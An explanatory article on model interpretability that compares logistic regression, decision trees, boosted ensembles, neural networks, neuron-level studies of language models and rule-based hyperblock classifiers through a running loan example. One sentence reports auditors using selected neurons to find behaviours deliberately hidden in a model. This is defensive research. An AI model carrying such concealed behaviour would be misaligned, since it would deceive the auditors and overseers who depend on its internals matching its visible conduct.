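# Transparent and Opaque Models in Machine Learning: Decision Boundaries, Interpretability and Accuracy

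## Decision boundaries and the two kinds of model

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applicants into likely to repay or likely to default. The known facts about a case are its features, and the class it belongs to is its label. If a bank looks at only two features, income and debt, every possible applicant is a point on a chart with income along one axis and debt along the other. The classifier divides the chart into regions, and the decision boundary is where its answer changes. Some classifiers have a boundary that a person can state in a sentence, while others have one that depends on thousands or billions of numbers and that no one can state. Since at least 2001, statisticians and computer scientists have disagreed about how much accuracy, if any, people give up when they require a boundary they can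 understand.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, set out the standard formal definitions. A predictor is a function from the space of features to the set of labels. A learner is a procedure that takes $n$ past cases (the training data), each with $m$ features and a known label, and returns a predictor. A predictor can do well on the training data by reproducing their quirks, so the analyst holds back other cases, the test data, and counts how often the predictions match the labels there. The task is classification when the label is a category and regression when it is a number, such as the sum a borrower will repay. Despite its name, logistic regression is a classification method. Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, with a named feature in each column, and much of the dispute over readable models concerns such data.

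Most classifiers do not go straight to a class. They compute an estimated probability $p(x)$ for a case $x$ and compare it with a threshold $\tau$. With two classes, the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two are equal:

$$\{x : p(x) = \tau\}$$

With three or more classes, a single threshold is no longer enough to define the boundary, and *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines it as the set of inputs where at least two classes tie for the highest probability.

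People choose the threshold after training. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, call it "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". A bank that lowers its threshold turns away fewer people who would have repaid and lends to more who will default. The usual value of 0.5 suits problems where the classes are about equally common and the two kinds of error are about equally costly, which is seldom true of loans.

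### Four boundaries for one loan decision

A hypothetical bank records income and debt in thousands of dollars and approves a loan when its model predicts a repayment probability of at least 0.5.

The simplest rule is one threshold on one feature, such as approving anyone with an income of 40 or more. The boundary is a vertical line at 40, and debt does not affect the decision.

Logistic regression uses both features. It treats the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a weighted sum, and training might produce

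$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2 + 0.1 \times \text{income} - 0.2 \times \text{debt}$$

The left side is zero when $p = 0.5$, so the boundary is the line where income equals 20 plus twice the debt. A reader needs no statistics to understand it, since for every extra thousand of debt, an applicant needs two thousand more in income. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 has log-odds of 2, which is a probability of about 0.88, and gets the loan. An applicant with an income of 40 and the same debt is exactly on the line. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.8, the line moves to income equals 33.9 plus twice the debt, with the same slope.

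A small decision tree is a series of yes/no questions, each about one feature. Here the opening question might be whether income is at least 50. Above that level the tree approves anyone with a debt under 30; below it, only people with a debt under 5. Because every question concerns one feature, every piece of the boundary runs parallel to an axis, and the whole is a staircase: level at a debt of 5, then up at an income of 50, then level again at a debt of 30. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, a borderline case for the logistic regression, gets a plain refusal. (A tree's predicted probability is constant within each region and jumps between regions, so strictly its boundary lies where the probability crosses the threshold.)

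A neural network can bend the boundary. A small one might have ten internal units. Each unit forms its own weighted sum of income and debt and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function $h$, and the network then adds up the ten results with further weights:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j \, h(a_j \times \text{income} + b_j \times \text{debt} + d_j)$$

If $h$ is smooth, the boundary is a smooth curve that can bend around a cluster of defaulters or follow the edge of a group that reliably repays.

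These shapes limit what each model can express. The standard example, which appears in the University of Toronto's *Decision Trees (and k-Nearest-Neighbours)*, puts one class at two opposite corners of a square and the other class at the remaining two. No straight line separates them, so logistic regression fails, while a tree with two levels of questions succeeds. Logistic regression works far more often than this two-dimensional example suggests, because with many features, say 50, a flat boundary usually can separate the classes.

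Two-dimensional charts also make the neural network look easier to interpret than it is. With two features, anyone can plot its decision boundary and see whom the bank will refuse. With thirty, the boundary can't be plotted, and the reader has only the formula. Readers can still understand the weighted sum and the short list of questions in that form, but not the network. The reason has to do with the network's parameters, the numbers set during training.

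### Parameters and readability

A model is parametric when the analyst fixes its form, and so its number of parameters, before training. This does not make it hard to read. The logistic regression above is parametric, with three parameters, and is about as readable as a model can be. The network is also parametric, with 41 parameters, but is hard to read. Decision trees can be readable too, though they are mostly nonparametric, since a tree can gain questions as the data grow. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes the trees from CART, a classic tree-growing algorithm of 1984, as nonparametric.

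A model's transparency depends on how many parameters it has and how they combine. In the logistic regression, the weight of −0.2 on debt means that another thousand of debt multiplies the odds of repayment by about 0.82, whatever the applicant's income. In the network, debt acts through ten weights. The effect of any one of them, say $b_3$, depends on $v_3$ and on where unit 3's sum falls along the bend in $h$, which depends on the applicant's income. Even in this small example, a loan officer could not say what any one of the network's 41 parameters means on its own.

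### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

A transparent model has a structure small and simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches a prediction. If a person cannot follow this process from the model's structure or parameters, the model is opaque, or a black box. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, also count a proprietary model as a black box, because outsiders cannot see how it works. Publishing a proprietary model would remove the secrecy, but a formula with a billion parameters would still be too complex to follow.

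"Follow" can itself mean several things. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three senses of transparency.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. The loan tree easily meets this standard because it requires only two questions per applicant. Lipton points out that even a very large tree can take little work to simulate, because the path that any one case takes through it may be short.

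A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A logistic regression on 200 plainly named features is too large for anyone to hold in mind, but each weight still describes the association between one feature and the outcome. Credit scoring relies on this property. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression on features such as debt ratio and number of late payments, and cites interpretability as a reason. A model that runs on anonymous or heavily engineered features is not decomposable, because its inputs lack intuitive meaning.

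Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For logistic regression, the error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, so training leads to one best answer. Bandeira and colleagues describe an exception in which some line separates the training classes perfectly. The weights then grow without limit, and analysts add a penalty on large weights to restore a unique solution. Neural networks have no comparable guarantee. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) reports training one small network 100 times on the same three-dimensional data, each time from new random starting weights, and finding 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

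A model can have one of these properties and lack another. The 200-feature regression is decomposable and its training is well understood, but nobody could simulate it in a short time. Lipton observes that human decision-makers have none of the three properties.

Humans offer accounts of their decisions after the event, and opaque models can have something similar. After training, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation of a model's predictions without changing the model. The explanation may be a sentence of text, a picture highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the output, or a set of similar past cases. Guidotti and colleagues treat designing a transparent model and reverse-engineering an explanation for an opaque one as separate problems.

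One way to explain an opaque model is to train a surrogate model, a transparent model that copies it. Suppose the bank keeps its neural network, collects the network's decisions for 1,000 applicants, and trains a small tree to reproduce them. If the tree and the network agree on 930 applicants, the tree's fidelity is 93%. Fidelity to the network differs from accuracy, which is agreement with what borrowers actually did, so a tree that closely copies an inaccurate network will also be inaccurate. For the other 70 applicants, the tree explains a decision that the network did not make.

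### Measures of performance

Four measures are commonly used to compare how well readable and opaque models predict. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of truly positive cases that the model finds). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. RMSE, the root mean squared error, is used for regression. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual numbers, so lower values are better.

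Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to understand, but also the easiest to misuse. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model that predicts "no" in all 36,524 cases, when the correct answer is "yes" in 25 of them. Its accuracy is 99.93% and its recall is zero. Accuracy and F1 depend on where the threshold places the boundary, whereas AUC covers every possible threshold and measures only how well the model ranks cases. Two models with the same AUC can still classify many applicants differently.

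### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Breiman famously claimed in a 2001 article that making a model more readable reduces its accuracy. He was a statistician at Berkeley who had earlier spent thirteen years as a consultant, and he knew from experience that readable models could be useful. In the late 1970s he studied delays in criminal cases in Colorado and presented a large decision tree to the state's judges. One of its splits set apart District N, where cases took longer, and on the way out Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

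Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability. He gave them a B for prediction, comparing them with random forests, a method he had helped to develop. A random forest consists of many trees, perhaps 50 or 100, each built with an element of chance, and it predicts the class that gets the most votes from the trees. He tested single trees against forests on ten data sets, and the forest had the lower test error on every one. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% in classifying breast tumours. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because no one can trace a vote among 100 trees back to a reason.

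He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the old maxim that simpler is better, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." The gain in accuracy varied in his own results. On a diabetes data set, the forest's error was 24.2% and the single tree's was 25.3%, a difference that many doctors would accept in order to have a model they could check. His simple models were also a narrow selection, mainly linear models and CART trees, and Rudin later made this the main point of her reply.

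Researchers have since taken three positions on the dilemma. Rudin and colleagues argue that people should build transparent models from the start, especially for high-stakes decisions, because there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Breiman advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model makes its predictions. Lipton doubts that any family of models, even linear ones, is inherently readable. On this view, readability depends on the particular model's size and who has to read it.

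## Why the parameters of a large model do not explain its decisions

The ten-unit loan network in the previous section has 41 parameters, and none of them means much alone. A network with two units is small enough to work through by hand, and it already has the same problem. Both units apply the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. For two features $x_1$ and $x_2$, the score is

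$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and the answer is positive when $f$ exceeds 0.5.

The units, A and B in the order of the formula, both depend on the features only through the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$. When $s$ is below 0, both units output zero, so $f = 0$. When $s$ is between 0 and 1, only A is active and $f = s$. When $s$ is above 1, both are active and $f = s - 2(s - 1) = 2 - s$. These three strips of the plane are the network's linear regions, the parts of the input space where a single linear formula gives the score.

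The score rises to 1 at $s = 1$ and then falls, crossing 0.5 at $s = 0.5$ and $s = 1.5$. The decision boundary is therefore a pair of parallel lines with the positive cases between them. This boundary solves the earlier problem that logistic regression could not solve, where each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) score 0, and the other two score 1. But 1.5, the position of one of the lines, is not among the parameters. It depends on A and B together, and a reader has to solve for it.

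### Why the size of a weight means nothing alone

Now multiply B's incoming weights and bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 0.2\,\text{ReLU}(10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10)$$

For any positive number $c$, ReLU$(cz)$ equals $c$ times ReLU$(z)$, so the two changes cancel and every input gets the same score as before. A reader who judged the units by their outgoing weights would think B twice as important as A in the original version, but a fifth as important in the new one. Any other positive factor also leaves the scores unchanged, and one can rescale each hidden unit separately, so infinitely many sets of parameters describe the same classifier.

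Weights in a logistic regression also change with the unit of measurement. If the bank records debt in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the weight on debt shrinks by a factor of 1,000, but the reader knows both units and can convert the weight. A hidden unit's output has no unit of measurement, and only the product of its incoming and outgoing weights affects the score. That product is −2 for B in both versions above.

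### How many regions a network can have

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on along a straight line or, with more than two features, along a flat surface. One line cuts the plane into two regions. Another line that crosses it makes four. A third line that crosses both at separate points passes through three of those regions and splits each, which makes seven. For $n$ units and $d$ features, the maximum is

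$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k}$$

With $n = 3$ and $d = 2$, the maximum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. (The network above could have had four regions, but its two lines are parallel.) With 100 units and 10 features, the maximum is about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$. Such a network has only 1,201 parameters, but inspecting that many regions at one per second would take more than 600,000 years.

The obstacle is somewhat smaller than the number of regions implies. A bank with 10,000 past applicants has cases in at most 10,000 regions, and most of the others may contain no plausible applicant. The theoretical maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found in 2019 that trained networks have far fewer, roughly as many as one would expect from the total number of units, however they are arranged in layers. Even so, a few thousand linear formulas are too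 many to read, and the next applicant may fall in a region where the bank has no past case.

### Hundreds of readable trees

Tree ensembles, like neural networks, are opaque, even though each tree is readable. Boosting fits a small tree, then another to the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. The model's score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. If the bank trains 300 trees with eight leaves each, an applicant lands in one leaf of every tree, so the score is a sum of 300 numbers.

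Each of these trees is easy to read on its own, but training fits tree 140 to the errors left by the previous 139, so it describes a correction to them and only indirectly describes who repays. It might add 0.02 to the score of applicants with an income above 62 and a debt below 11, while forty other trees lower the same applicants' scores. If the ensemble has 100 distinct thresholds on each of 10 features, they also divide the feature space into $101^{10}$ boxes, or about $10^{20}$, and each box can have its own score.

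The bank can still rerun the model on a changed application in a fraction of a second, for example to check whether another ten thousand in income would have helped. Finding the smallest change that would have helped is much harder, because there are so many combinations to try.

### The cost of answering "why"

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made this difficulty precise. They treat a model as a function from $n$ yes/no features to a yes/no answer, and study how fast the computation needed to answer certain questions about a decision grows with the model's size. For a given question, they consider one kind of model more interpretable than another if the question belongs to a strictly easier complexity class for the first kind than for the second.

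Their questions correspond to things a refused applicant might ask. What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change for approval? Do my debts and late payments alone guarantee refusal, whatever else is in the file? (If they do, they are a "sufficient reason".) What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? And if the bank knew only some of the facts, how many of the possible ways to fill in the rest would lead to approval? Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the analysis to ensembles, and found that tree ensembles fall into the same classes as ReLU networks:

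| Question about one decision | Single tree | Linear model | Tree ensemble or ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that flip the answer | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Whether a given set of facts guarantees the answer | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees the answer | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Number of ways to fill in missing facts that give a positive answer | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

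"Polynomial" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no algorithm runs in polynomial time on every instance of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem. Problems complete for $\Sigma_2^p$ are harder still, and probably stay hard even for a program that could solve any NP problem in one step. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

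The smallest change to the input that changes the decision is easy to find in a linear model because the features do not interact. A program ranks the features by how far flipping each one would move the score towards the boundary, then flips them in that order until the decision changes. In a network, flipping one feature can switch units on or off, which alters the effect of flipping the next, so the ranking becomes unreliable.

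Even a single tree can be hard to explain. The loan tree from the previous section refuses an applicant with a debt of 40 whatever their income, since it never approves a debt of 30 or more. The path to the refusal tests both income and debt, but debt alone is sufficient. This is easy to see in a tree with two questions. In a large tree, the path still gives a sufficient reason, but Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest one is NP-complete. The problem remains hard if the facts only have to guarantee the answer with high probability. As *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) recounts, even finding a set of such facts with no smaller subset that would also suffice is NP-hard for a single tree.

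For ensembles, the number of trees matters more than their size. Bassan and colleagues proved that every question in the table stays intractable even when each tree has a small constant size. If the number of trees is fixed, all the questions except the one about the smallest guaranteeing set can be answered in polynomial time. Their algorithms take on the order of $m^k$ steps for $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each. With eight leaves per tree, that is 512 combinations for three trees and about $10^{271}$ for 300. They therefore advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones. Ensembles of linear models are harder still, since finding the smallest change is NP-complete even for two models voting together.

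These results fit the common opinion that trees and linear models are easier to explain than networks, but, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, they concern how quickly a computer can find an explanation, not how easily a person can understand it. A linear model with 10,000 features gets the same entries in the table as one with three. The shortest sufficient reason might list 200 features, which would be of little use to the applicant even if the computer found it quickly.

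The analysis is also about the worst case. Researchers regularly translate tree ensembles into logical formulas and give them to general-purpose solvers, which can quickly solve some problems that are intractable in theory. A model can also be hard for a computer to analyze in this sense but fairly easy for a person to understand. In an additive model, the score is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that finding the smallest change is NP-complete with continuous features for Explainable Boosting Machines, which build those curves from small boosted trees. The problem takes polynomial time when each feature takes one of a small fixed set of values, or when the curves are splines (smooth joined polynomials). In all these cases, a person can see at once from a plot where each curve is high or low.

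The table covers only single decisions, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the framework to questions about a whole model's behaviour. The ranking of models depends on the question. A tree ranks above a linear model on counting but below it on the smallest sufficient reason, so this approach doesn't give a single scale of interpretability.

### Exact formulas at one input

Opacity is partial, though. For a ReLU network, anyone with the parameters can read off the exact formula that produced a given decision. Feed in the case $x$ and note which hidden units are active. The inactive ones contribute nothing, and the active ones just pass on their weighted sums. With one hidden layer, if $S$ is the set of active units, unit $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weight $v_j$, and $c$ is the output bias, the score is

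$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j \in S} v_j \,(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

This is a linear formula with one weight per feature. Rescaling does not affect it, since only the products $v_j w_j$ and $v_j b_j$ appear. The same procedure works layer by layer in deeper networks. Lingyang Chu and colleagues published the procedure in 2018 as OpenBox, along with the inequalities that define the region where the formula holds. The formula is exact, unlike the approximate linear formula that LIME, a popular post-hoc method, fits around a case.

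The formula for a single case holds only over a limited range of inputs. At (0.2, 0.2) in the two-unit network, only unit A is active, so the formula is $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the score is 0.4, just short of a positive answer. The formula correctly predicts that raising $x_1$ by a little more than 0.1 makes the answer positive. But a much larger rise can make it negative again. If $x_1$ rises by 1.2, to 1.4, unit B switches on and the weights on both features change from +1 to −1. The true score is then 0.4, although the original formula gives 1.6.

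With two units, it is easy to see where the formula stops being valid. A network with thousands of units has thousands of such switching points, and a modest change to an application might cross several. The local formula is then reliable for tiny changes, but applicants usually want to know about bigger ones, such as paying off a loan. It also does not apply to other applicants unless they fall in the same region.

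OpenBox does not apply to the largest models either. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are not piecewise linear because they multiply input-dependent quantities together. Researchers trying to interpret transformers have mostly looked for meaning in their internal units.

### What individual neurons reveal

In this research, a neuron is a hidden unit in one of the transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which resemble the small networks above. The model multiplies the neuron's activation, a single number, by a fixed vector and adds the result to its running internal representation of the text. Rescaling makes raw weights meaningless, but it does not affect this kind of study, because a rescaled ReLU neuron activates on the same inputs and contributes the same amount.

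For years most researchers thought neurons were unreadable because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous example, from a network trained on photographs, fired for car fronts as well as for the faces of cats, and language models seemed to contain many neurons that mixed topics just as arbitrarily. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and trained separate models, called sparse autoencoders, to extract cleaner features.

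In late 2026 several groups argued that this was too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata thinks that most apparently arbitrary mixtures come from neurons extending their original responses to related patterns during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how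 weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job.

The idea has some independent support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Contributing one concept at a time is a weaker property than having one main job. One neuron in their study adds "John" to the output both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who had seen this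 neuron fire only on Bible passages would be surprised that it also fires on prompts about John the Ripper.

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Most of the neuron activations in these experts matter little, since switching off the weakest 92.2% raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

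These predictions are about individual neurons, not the model's decisions. Suppose a bank used a language model to screen letters from applicants, and one neuron's description was "mentions of missed payments". A loan officer could predict that the neuron would fire on a particular letter, but whether the model would then recommend refusal would also depend on which other neurons fired and how later layers combined their outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts.

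A large model needs many neurons to process each token, and the number grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Boosted trees have the same problem at nearly a thousandth of the scale. Each part may be readable, but no one can add them all up. The study didn't test whether most neurons have one job, so it doesn't contradict that finding, but it does make it doubtful that a reader could get from neurons to a decision without some way of grouping them.

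Other researchers are more sceptical of the argument. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. The two estimates measure different things, since someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of how the neurons work together.

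Partial knowledge of a model can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model. An auditor may be able to tell from a handful of neurons whether a model has learned something dangerous, even though the loan applicant can't use them to find out why the loan was refused.

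### Inside tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large transformer pretrained on many tables. The bank gives it the data and outcomes of past applicants along with the new applicant's data, and the model predicts the new outcome without further training. Some of these models now rival or beat tuned boosted trees in accuracy. Their parameters are the same whether the table describes loans or tumours, so the bank's rule for granting loans exists only in the activations the model computes from the bank's table, not in the parameters.

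In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) looked for structure in those activations in TabPFN v2, one of the best-known models of this kind. They generated data from known formulas, such as $z = a \cdot b + c$, and trained linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a chosen quantity from the activations. The product $a \cdot b$ was easy to recover from the middle layers but harder to recover from later ones. Probes could recover the final answer by layer 5, but the model's own output stage gave the right value only when applied around layer 8. TabPFN seems to do the multiplication before the addition when it computes such a formula.

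Gupta and colleagues used other probes to look for the coefficients of a linear relationship, the closest equivalent to the weights of a logistic regression. The probes failed when the researchers ran the model separately on many tables and pooled the activations. They succeeded only when the researchers merged the tables into one, with an extra column to indicate which coefficients applied, and even then the researchers suspect that the probes were detecting which original table a row came from. So there is probably no fixed place in TabPFN where an auditor could look up the weight on debt for each bank. The probes also worked because the researchers already knew the formula. With real loans, nobody knows what intermediate quantity to look for, and finding one in the activations would not prove that later layers use it.

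Much of the depth of tabular foundation models is replaceable. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced a run of consecutive transformer blocks in eight such models with one affine map, a weighted sum plus a constant, fitted to reproduce the activations at the end of the run. Across 171 classification datasets, replacing half the blocks lowered the median AUC by at most 0.002. The blocks do contribute something, since most models collapsed when all but one block were deleted and no map took their place. Even with the map, keeping only one block made some models perform much worse on particular tasks. The largest average loss, 0.128, was on a dataset whose labels follow a logical rule.

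An affine map is the same kind of mathematical object as the formula of a logistic regression, but it is harder to read because its inputs and outputs are internal activations rather than quantities such as income and debt. The model's remaining blocks are also still nonlinear. An engineer can use the result to predict that a half-sized model will rank applicants almost as well as the original, but a loan officer cannot use it to predict which applicants will be refused.

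## Trees, rules and boxes as readable boundaries

A loan officer can read a decision boundary directly if it consists of limits on named features, such as debt under 30 or income of at least 50. Decision trees, rule lists, rule sets and boxes all have boundaries of this kind. The regions on either side consist of one or more rectangles (boxes in more than two dimensions).

### From a tree to rules

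In the loan tree from earlier, the income test cuts the chart in two with a vertical line, and each of the two debt tests cuts one of the halves horizontally. This leaves four rectangles, one for each leaf (the end of a path, where the tree gives its answer). Joining the tests along a path with "and" turns each leaf into an if-then rule:

- If income is at least 50 and debt is under 30, approve.
- If income is at least 50 and debt is 30 or more, refuse.
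- If income is under 50 and debt is under 5, approve.
- If income is under 50 and debt is 5 or more, refuse.

Exactly one of these rules applies to any applicant, because every test sends a case down one branch or the other.

A rule list is often shorter than a tree. The reader goes through the rules in order, and the first one whose conditions hold gives the answer. The loan tree is equivalent to this list: if debt is under 5, approve; otherwise, if income is at least 50 and debt is under 30, approve; otherwise, refuse. But each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did, so the last rule in a list of twenty has nineteen unstated exceptions.

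The rules in a rule set have no order. A two-class set usually lists only the conditions for a positive answer, and satisfying any one rule is enough. For example, a set might contain the rules "approve if debt is under 5" and "approve if income is at least 50 and debt is under 30". Someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 3 satisfies both, but both lead to approval. If a set has rules for several classes, overlapping rules can contradict each other, so the model needs a way to resolve conflicts. Rudin and colleagues point out that a rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, that any tree can be rewritten as a list, and that the leaves of a tree form a rule set.

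### Hyperblocks

A box sets a lower limit $m_i$ and an upper limit $M_i$ on each of $n$ features:

$$H = \{x : m_i \le x_i \le M_i \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n\}$$

If a box's limits on a feature span that feature's whole range, the reader can ignore the feature. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Self-Service High-Risk Decision-Making* (Recaido and Kovalerchuk, 2022) defines the same kind of box by its centre $c_i$ and side length $L_i$ on each feature, so that $|x_i - c_i| \le L_i/2$. It also notes that a box is only as readable as its features. For example, a loan officer understands a limit on debt but not a limit on a weighted mixture of thirty columns.

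Every leaf of a tree is a box. A group at Central Washington University builds classifiers from boxes that don't belong to a tree. These boxes, called hyperblocks, each have a class label. Unlike the leaves of a tree, hyperblocks can overlap and leave gaps between them.

*Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* (Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk, 2025) describes the group's method. The program first looks along single features for intervals that contain training cases of only one class, and makes small boxes from them. Every training case gets a box at this stage, even if the box holds only that case. The program then tries to merge boxes of the same class. Suppose one box of reliable borrowers covers incomes of 40–50 and debts of 0–8, and another covers incomes of 55–70 and debts of 5–12. The merged box runs from the lower minimum to the higher maximum on each feature,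 so it covers incomes of 40–70 and debts of 0–12. If a past defaulter had an income of 45 and a debt of 10, that person would fall inside the merged box though outside both originals, and the program would reject the merger. When no more mergers are possible, the program drops any box that still holds only one case.

The program then simplifies the boxes. It widens a box's limits on one feature to the full range and keeps the change if no training case from another class falls inside. This can remove most of a box's conditions. The program also assigns each training case to the largest box that contains it and deletes boxes left with too few cases. It can also use "or" to join two boxes that differ on one feature, for example an income of 20–30 or 50–60 with the same limits on debt. If a new case falls in no box, the program counts the features on which each past case is close to it and takes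 a vote among the most similar past cases.

On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 683 cases and nine features, Snyder and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.6%, averaged over ten rounds that were each tested on a different tenth of the data. Their model used about ten boxes with fewer than 30 conditions in total. An earlier version reached 97.7% with about 38 boxes and 339 conditions. In the new model, one box with limits on only four features contained 93% of the benign cases, and a doctor could read the whole model on one page.

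The method is much less readable on images of handwritten digits, where the features are the brightnesses of 784 pixels. To separate 2s from 7s, it used an average of 44 boxes and 749 conditions and was 98.87% accurate. For all ten digits, it needed 2,534 boxes and 1.43 million conditions and was 94.4% accurate, against 99.77% for a neural network from 2012. The boxes covered only 70% of the test images, and the vote among similar cases decided the rest. A person can still trace every decision, as Snyder and colleagues argue, but these boxes average about 560 brightness limits each, which is too many to be a useful explanation.

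### Greedy trees and optimal sparse trees

Most trees in practical use come from greedy algorithms such as CART, which choose one split at a time. As *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) explains, these algorithms score how mixed a group of cases is. CART uses the Gini impurity, which can be scaled so that an evenly mixed group scores 1 and a pure group scores 0:

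$$G(p) = 4p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of positive cases. If 60 of 100 applicants repaid, the impurity is 0.96. Suppose a split on income creates two groups of 50, with 45 applicants who repaid in one and 15 in the other. The groups' impurities are 0.36 and 0.84, which average 0.60, so the split gains 0.36. CART computes this gain for every feature and threshold, makes the best split, and repeats this within each group. Afterwards it usually prunes branches that help little. It never revises a split near the top, even if that split turns out to be a poor choice once later splits are made.

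The alternative is to define what makes a whole tree good and search for the best one. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimise

$$R = \text{error} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

where the error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong. The analyst chooses $\lambda$, which is the price of a leaf. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worthwhile if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. GOSDT, the successor algorithm from Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, uses the same kind of objective, searches faster and can optimise other measures, such as AUC.

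The difference can affect readability as well as accuracy. Rudin and colleagues compare CART and GOSDT on Monk 2, a classic test problem. CART's tree had 16 leaves, while GOSDT's had nine and was more accurate on new cases.

### When no first split helps

The clearest failure of greedy growing is on the XOR pattern, which logistic regression also failed to separate earlier. Suppose there are 25 cases at each corner of a square, with positives at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and negatives at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A tree with no splits gets half of them wrong. A vertical or horizontal cut through the middle leaves 25 positives and 25 negatives on each side, so neither the error nor the Gini impurity improves. A greedy algorithm that requires some improvement therefore stops immediately, with a single leaf and an error of 50%.

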